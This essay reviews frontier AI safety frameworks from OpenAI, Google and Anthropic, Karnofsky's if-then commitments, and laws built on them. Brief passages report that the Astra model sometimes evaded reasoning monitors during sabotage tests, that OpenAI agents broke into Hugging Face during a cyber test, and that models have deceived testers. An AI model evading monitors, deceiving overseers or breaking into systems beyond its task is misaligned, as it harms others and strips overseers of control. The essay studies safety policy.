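OpenAI replaced the beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. It now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It handles persuasion under other policies and treats nuclear and radiological threats as a subject for further research. It dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no part in practice. It also stopped tying tests to effective compute, since new methods of reasoning could make models more capable without as much extra training. Instead, it tests any new deployment that could plausibly cross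 a threshold its existing safeguards do not cover.

The remaining levels apply to capability alone. A model rated "high" needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. If a model is rated "critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. This is closer to ARC Evals' proposal than the beta was. For each safeguard, staff must now also choose a measure of how well it works and a minimum score.

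They set that score themselves. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman said the new version was clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but complained that it generally did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. For that reason, he wrote, it "isn't much of a commitment".

The second version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a "high" or "critical" system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Suppose a rival's filters stop half of all attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and OpenAI's stop 99 per cent. OpenAI could argue that anyone who wants such help can already get it from the rival, and relax its own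 filters until they stop 60 per cent. These conditions prevent OpenAI from doing this secretly or dropping to the rival's level, but they still allow the least careful company to cause others to weaken their safeguards.

The "critical" rule was first tested in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was "critical", because the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human guidance. It released Astra two days later, after judging that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk.

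The framework clearly had some effect, but how much is hard to tell. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the findings about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it was holding back its largest planned run. It resumed a large run on 28 August. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) connects the two-week pause only with the break-in, so that accident may have done as much as a threshold to stop the training.

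The decision to release Astra also shows how much still depends on OpenAI's own judgement of its safeguards. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI was relying on further layers of protection to catch the requests that Astra did not refuse. One defence against the model acting on its own is a system that monitors its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. The framework does not specify how to weigh these results against one another.

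OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became "critical". Two weeks before it declared that Astra had become critical, it promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment, but the declaration still linked to the April 2025 version. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times had meanwhile reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

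### Google's later versions

Google has revised its framework three times, and version 3.1, released on 17 April 2026, was still the newest in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Version 3.1 specifies much of what version 1.0 left open. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has five critical capability levels (CCLs) and recommends a security level for each. For CBRN threats, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, it recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but not against the most capable states. It recommends stronger security for models that have substantially accelerated AI research, and the strongest for those that can replace a whole team of Google's researchers.

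Google also added two lower "Tracked Capability Levels". One covers CBRN attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. The other covers models with enough situational awareness and ability to avoid oversight that Google cannot rule out that they would seriously undermine human control. This partly fills the gap on misalignment in version 1.0. Before releasing a model that has reached a CCL, Google must also write a safety case, which argues that the remaining risk is acceptable in a form that colleagues or outsiders could assess.

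These levels are recommendations, and Google can decide that less is enough. It may treat its security as adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. When deciding whether to release a model that people could misuse, it may consider whether a comparable model is already available with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not require itself to announce when it lowers its requirements for this reason. For models that can accelerate AI research, Google does not list rivals' safeguards among the grounds for release, but it can still judge its security by comparison with theirs.

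Google's reasoning resembles Anthropic's in February 2026. Google argues that some protections do society little good unless every relevant company adopts them, and it says the whole field must adopt the highest security level it recommends. It leaves the decision on release to an "appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed the lower thresholds and tighter security but found the governance section thin and the framework too reliant on internal judgement.

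Google withheld its Gemini 4 Argon model from the general public for the time being in September 2026, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The following month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating parts of the work. A few weeks later, Anthropic declared its own threshold for AI research met. The two companies may disagree about the facts less than this suggests, because their thresholds differ. Google's depends on whether a model "has been used" to speed up progress, whereas Anthropic's can also be met by a forecast, so two companies in the same position could reach opposite conclusions.

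## What did Karnofsky add by calling these policies if-then commitments?

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky argued that three company policies with different titles and vocabularies largely shared one form, which regulators could use as well as companies. He had helped design the practice, which was already a year old, and he borrowed the name. He added a general definition with a detailed example, and a forecast of how voluntary promises might become law.

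### Where the idea and the phrase came from

Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to define responsible scaling policies and argue for them publicly. He spent much of the following year privately encouraging companies to adopt them. He was more worried about the danger than the policies might suggest. In an October 2023 post, he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at between 10 and 90 per cent if AI capable of this arrived fairly soon on the existing path. He wrote that if everyone had agreed with him, the world would have paused work on more capable general AI and on the hardware for it, possibly for decades.

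Most people did not agree with Karnofsky, so he favoured RSPs because people less worried than he was could also accept them. He hoped they would lead to regulation, which he thought was necessary and should be stricter than the companies' own rules. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, published Karnofsky's paper on 13 September 2024. In the acknowledgements, he credited the term "if-then commitments" to another paper, which he linked to without naming it. He almost certainly meant *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), in which Bengio, Hinton and many other AI scientists and scholars asked major companies to "lay out if-then commitments", meaning specific safety measures they would take if their systems turned out to have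 "red-line capabilities".

That paper came out on 24 October 2023, according to CHAI's publication notice (2023), so the phrase was public four weeks after ARC Evals' post and almost eleven months before Karnofsky's paper. Bengio and colleagues kept the phrase in the revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They added that regulators should draw on the best companies' commitments when setting standards for everyone, and that some government policies should take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities.

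In 2023, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" cited no source for the phrase "if-then commitments", so it is unclear whether the idea came from ARC Evals. At least one of its co-authors, Anca Dragan, was later linked to such a policy, as she helped announce Google DeepMind's framework in May 2024.

Their definition did not require a company to wait until its safety measures were ready. They wanted governments to have the power to pause development, and saw the companies' commitments as a stopgap until regulation arrived. Karnofsky used their phrase for ARC Evals' fuller idea, which included the delay.

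### One form for three policies

Karnofsky stated the commitment in general terms and called the capability that triggers it the "tripwire capability". This general form does not specify who sets the tripwire or who enforces the response, so a company can adopt such a commitment voluntarily, a regulator can impose it, and a government institute can publish its own list of tripwires for comparison with the companies' lists.

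Karnofsky also applied the if-then idea to models whose weights anyone can download. He suggested that people ask which capabilities would make a particular release too dangerous, instead of arguing about whether such releases are good or bad. He allowed that the tripwires might differ from those for other models, because open models have large benefits that a ban would sacrifice.

Karnofsky found that OpenAI's framework fitted the if-then form well. Its "high" and "critical" levels worked as tripwires for release and further development, respectively, and its description of biological risk was close to his own example. Anthropic's policy included similar protections and an explicit promise to pause, but its trigger, a substantial rise in the risk of catastrophe, was less specific. Google DeepMind's framework had a similar trigger but did not say which protections went with it. Karnofsky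 noted this gap but still concluded that all three overlapped significantly with his form. That was generous to DeepMind, which had promised much less than the others, and the shared name makes this difference easy to overlook.

The if-then form had already spread beyond these companies. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. They included Meta, Mistral and xAI, which had all released open models. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. If it could not, it promised "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy the model at all. The thresholds were based on risk, not capability alone, and the companies were to take advice on them from bodies such as their home governments. But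 each company wrote its own framework and assessed its own models.

### The example in detail

Karnofsky's Carnegie paper uses an example about chemical and biological weapons, which he wrote himself so that no company's commercial or legal concerns would shape it. The tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests in the footnotes that this person would probably have a college education but no deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months, and that a substantial chance might be anything above 10 per cent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but mentions Covid-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point.

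If a model has this capability, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both must not deploy or keep the model, which probably means pausing development at the first signs that the tripwire is near. This was stricter than ARC Evals' sample rule, which let such a developer keep the model.

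Testing the tripwire directly is out of the question, because it would require people to make and release weapons. Testers would have to give novices the money, the time and the model, give a control group only search engines and textbooks, and count the successes. If 29 novices had the model and all of them failed, the testers could be about 95 per cent confident that the true chance of success was below 10 per cent, because 0.9 to the 29th power is just under 0.05. The budgets for those 29 novices alone would total about $1.5 million.

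Karnofsky therefore described several substitutes. Participants could work with a harmless pathogen that presents similar laboratory problems. A human expert could stand in for a future AI by advising novices over a chat service, which would show where in the process advice helps most. The most common tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as asking a model questions about biology.

These simple tests are useful mainly while models fail them. They are easier than helping someone build a weapon, so a model that fails them is unlikely to be a good adviser, but passing them doesn't show that a model would be. Once models pass, a company needs slower and more expensive tests, which may also be inconclusive. Nine months after Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, Karnofsky reported that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a well-resourced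 randomised trial.

### What he conceded

Karnofsky anticipated part of this problem in 2024. He thought it would probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely, partly because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models. He also warned against assuming that the commitments would be good enough to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if these arrived within a few years.

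He also thought if-then commitments work best where people can prevent a small number of distinct disasters. Where harm builds up through many smaller incidents, he thought it might be better to watch for problems and react. Companies might also be preparing for the wrong disasters, though he expected some protections, such as strong security for model weights, to help against dangers nobody had thought of yet.

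Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities in the long run. He suggested that early commitments could contain an "escape clause" to deal with reckless rivals. In his sample wording, a company could stop keeping its commitments if someone not keeping them was "close to building more capable models than ours". He cited METR's exception clause for more detailed language, but his own wording left out the duties in that clause.

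Anthropic added a comparable exception to its policy a month later. Karnofsky says he began advising the company heavily on the policy around then. People close to the policy were therefore discussing the idea well before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though this doesn't show that Karnofsky suggested the exception.

### Conditions that AI has already met

Some critics doubt that anyone will act when the "if" condition is met. One imagined a commitment written in 2020 that would have made companies pause if an AI system seemed deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things. The critic argued that companies should act as though they had signed that commitment, and pause until safety researchers at least agree on what protections are needed.

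The conditions are easy to choose in hindsight, though. Someone writing in 2020 would have been guessing which signs mattered, and a model that deceives its testers may still be too weak to do great harm. People learn more about a danger as it gets closer, so they sometimes have good reason to move a threshold.

But companies have also changed thresholds they had written down, as Anthropic did with its autonomy threshold in 2024. Even if that change was reasonable, as a company's models approach any threshold, it could decide that the capability does not warrant the protections after all. An if-then commitment is supposed to prevent this by settling the response in advance.

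The critic also said that nobody had stopped. This was less true by the end of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both delayed some training. But both companies kept the decision to resume for themselves, whereas the critic wanted safety researchers to have to agree first.

### The forecast and the laws

Karnofsky's Carnegie paper included a possible timetable. For one or two years, more companies and other institutions would publish voluntary commitments and learn which ones worked. After that, the emphasis would move to formal industry standards and outside audits. Perhaps two years after the paper's publication, governments could write regulations based on commitments that had proved practical.

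Governments started sooner than that. The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. All three draw on the companies' policies.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law also requires developers to have such a framework and follow it. But neither law specifies a capability at which a developer must stop. Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons, so a company that deletes a promise to pause can still comply. The fines make published promises more serious than they were in 2023, but give companies a reason to promise less.

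The European code comes closer to a duty to pause. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing a model, or to release it, only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. But they set the criteria for "acceptable" themselves, and signing is voluntary. It is one way for them to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Karnofsky was therefore right that the form would enter the law, and if anything too cautious about the timing. He had expected regulators to wait until specific protections and tests had been shown to work. Instead, they mostly required companies to write policies and follow them. In February 2026 he acknowledged that no regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause under certain circumstances. One reader objected that the European code already did, and its wording supports this. But how much the code would restrain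 a company depends on who decides whether a risk is acceptable, and for now the company mostly decides.

### Karnofsky's case against promising to pause alone

By then, Karnofsky was working for Anthropic, where the policy had been his main responsibility since January 2025. He had been pushing for a year for the company to withdraw its promise to pause. When it did so in version 3.0, he published a long defence of the decision, stressing that the views were his own.

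Karnofsky recalled that he and METR had three goals for the original project: to make companies work urgently on protections, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build a common understanding of the risks. He wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal.

Karnofsky thought Anthropic's policy had partly succeeded in making the company work on protections. He believed its models were harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been. This required researchers to build filters, engineers to run them cheaply, and other staff to handle complaints and requests for exemptions. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal. He was unsure whether this particular goal deserved so much effort, and he thought the policy's effect on security was mixed.

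Karnofsky also saw some progress on understanding the risks. To explain publicly why it met the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to gather information from across the company, which showed staff where their protections were weakest. When someone later proposed loosening a filter, colleagues would point out that they would have to justify the change in the next report.

Karnofsky's argument against the promise to pause was mostly about the levels after ASL-3. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood the policy to require the company to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves once that happened. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He expected some rivals to treat a pause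 as an opportunity, and he thought Anthropic would simply look alarmist in the existing political climate. He now preferred ambitious but achievable goals, because staff could plan for them.

This is a sensible way to get work done, but the goals are no longer based on what protections would be enough for the danger, as they were in the original policy. A company that bases its goals on what it can achieve may meet them all and still have a dangerous model. Karnofsky accepted that the new policy could not guarantee low risk by itself, and said he had never believed the old one could either.

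Karnofsky still thought a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances. But he had very little confidence that he could specify those circumstances in advance, since they would depend on politics and on what evidence other people found convincing. This was his clearest departure from the 2024 paper, because an if-then commitment specifies in advance the circumstances that call for action.

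Readers disagreed about whether he had changed his position. Some quoted his 2024 definition, which included a promise to delay "if needed" and made no exception for rivals. Karnofsky answered that his writing had always relied on policy action, not on companies stopping voluntarily, and had generally discussed escape clauses. The paper supports him on both points. But in 2026 he wrote that he did not think unilateral commitments were ever a good idea. Few readers could have guessed this in 2024, when he cited Anthropic's promise to pause as an example of an if-then commitment without saying that he thought it unwise.

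One prominent critic accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent and criticized Anthropic instead. The critic said employees had described the policy more than a dozen times as binding the company to a mast. Karnofsky suspected there was some truth to such claims, but he could not recall encountering such promises and had seen few specifics about who had made them.

OpenAI has since proposed a collective version, which would address companies' fear of being the only one to stop. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that on 30 November its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far their systems surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up; its chief scientist had suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's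 Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that the companies' scores are not comparable, because each company tests on its own code. He also said that a limit based only on this measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its score.
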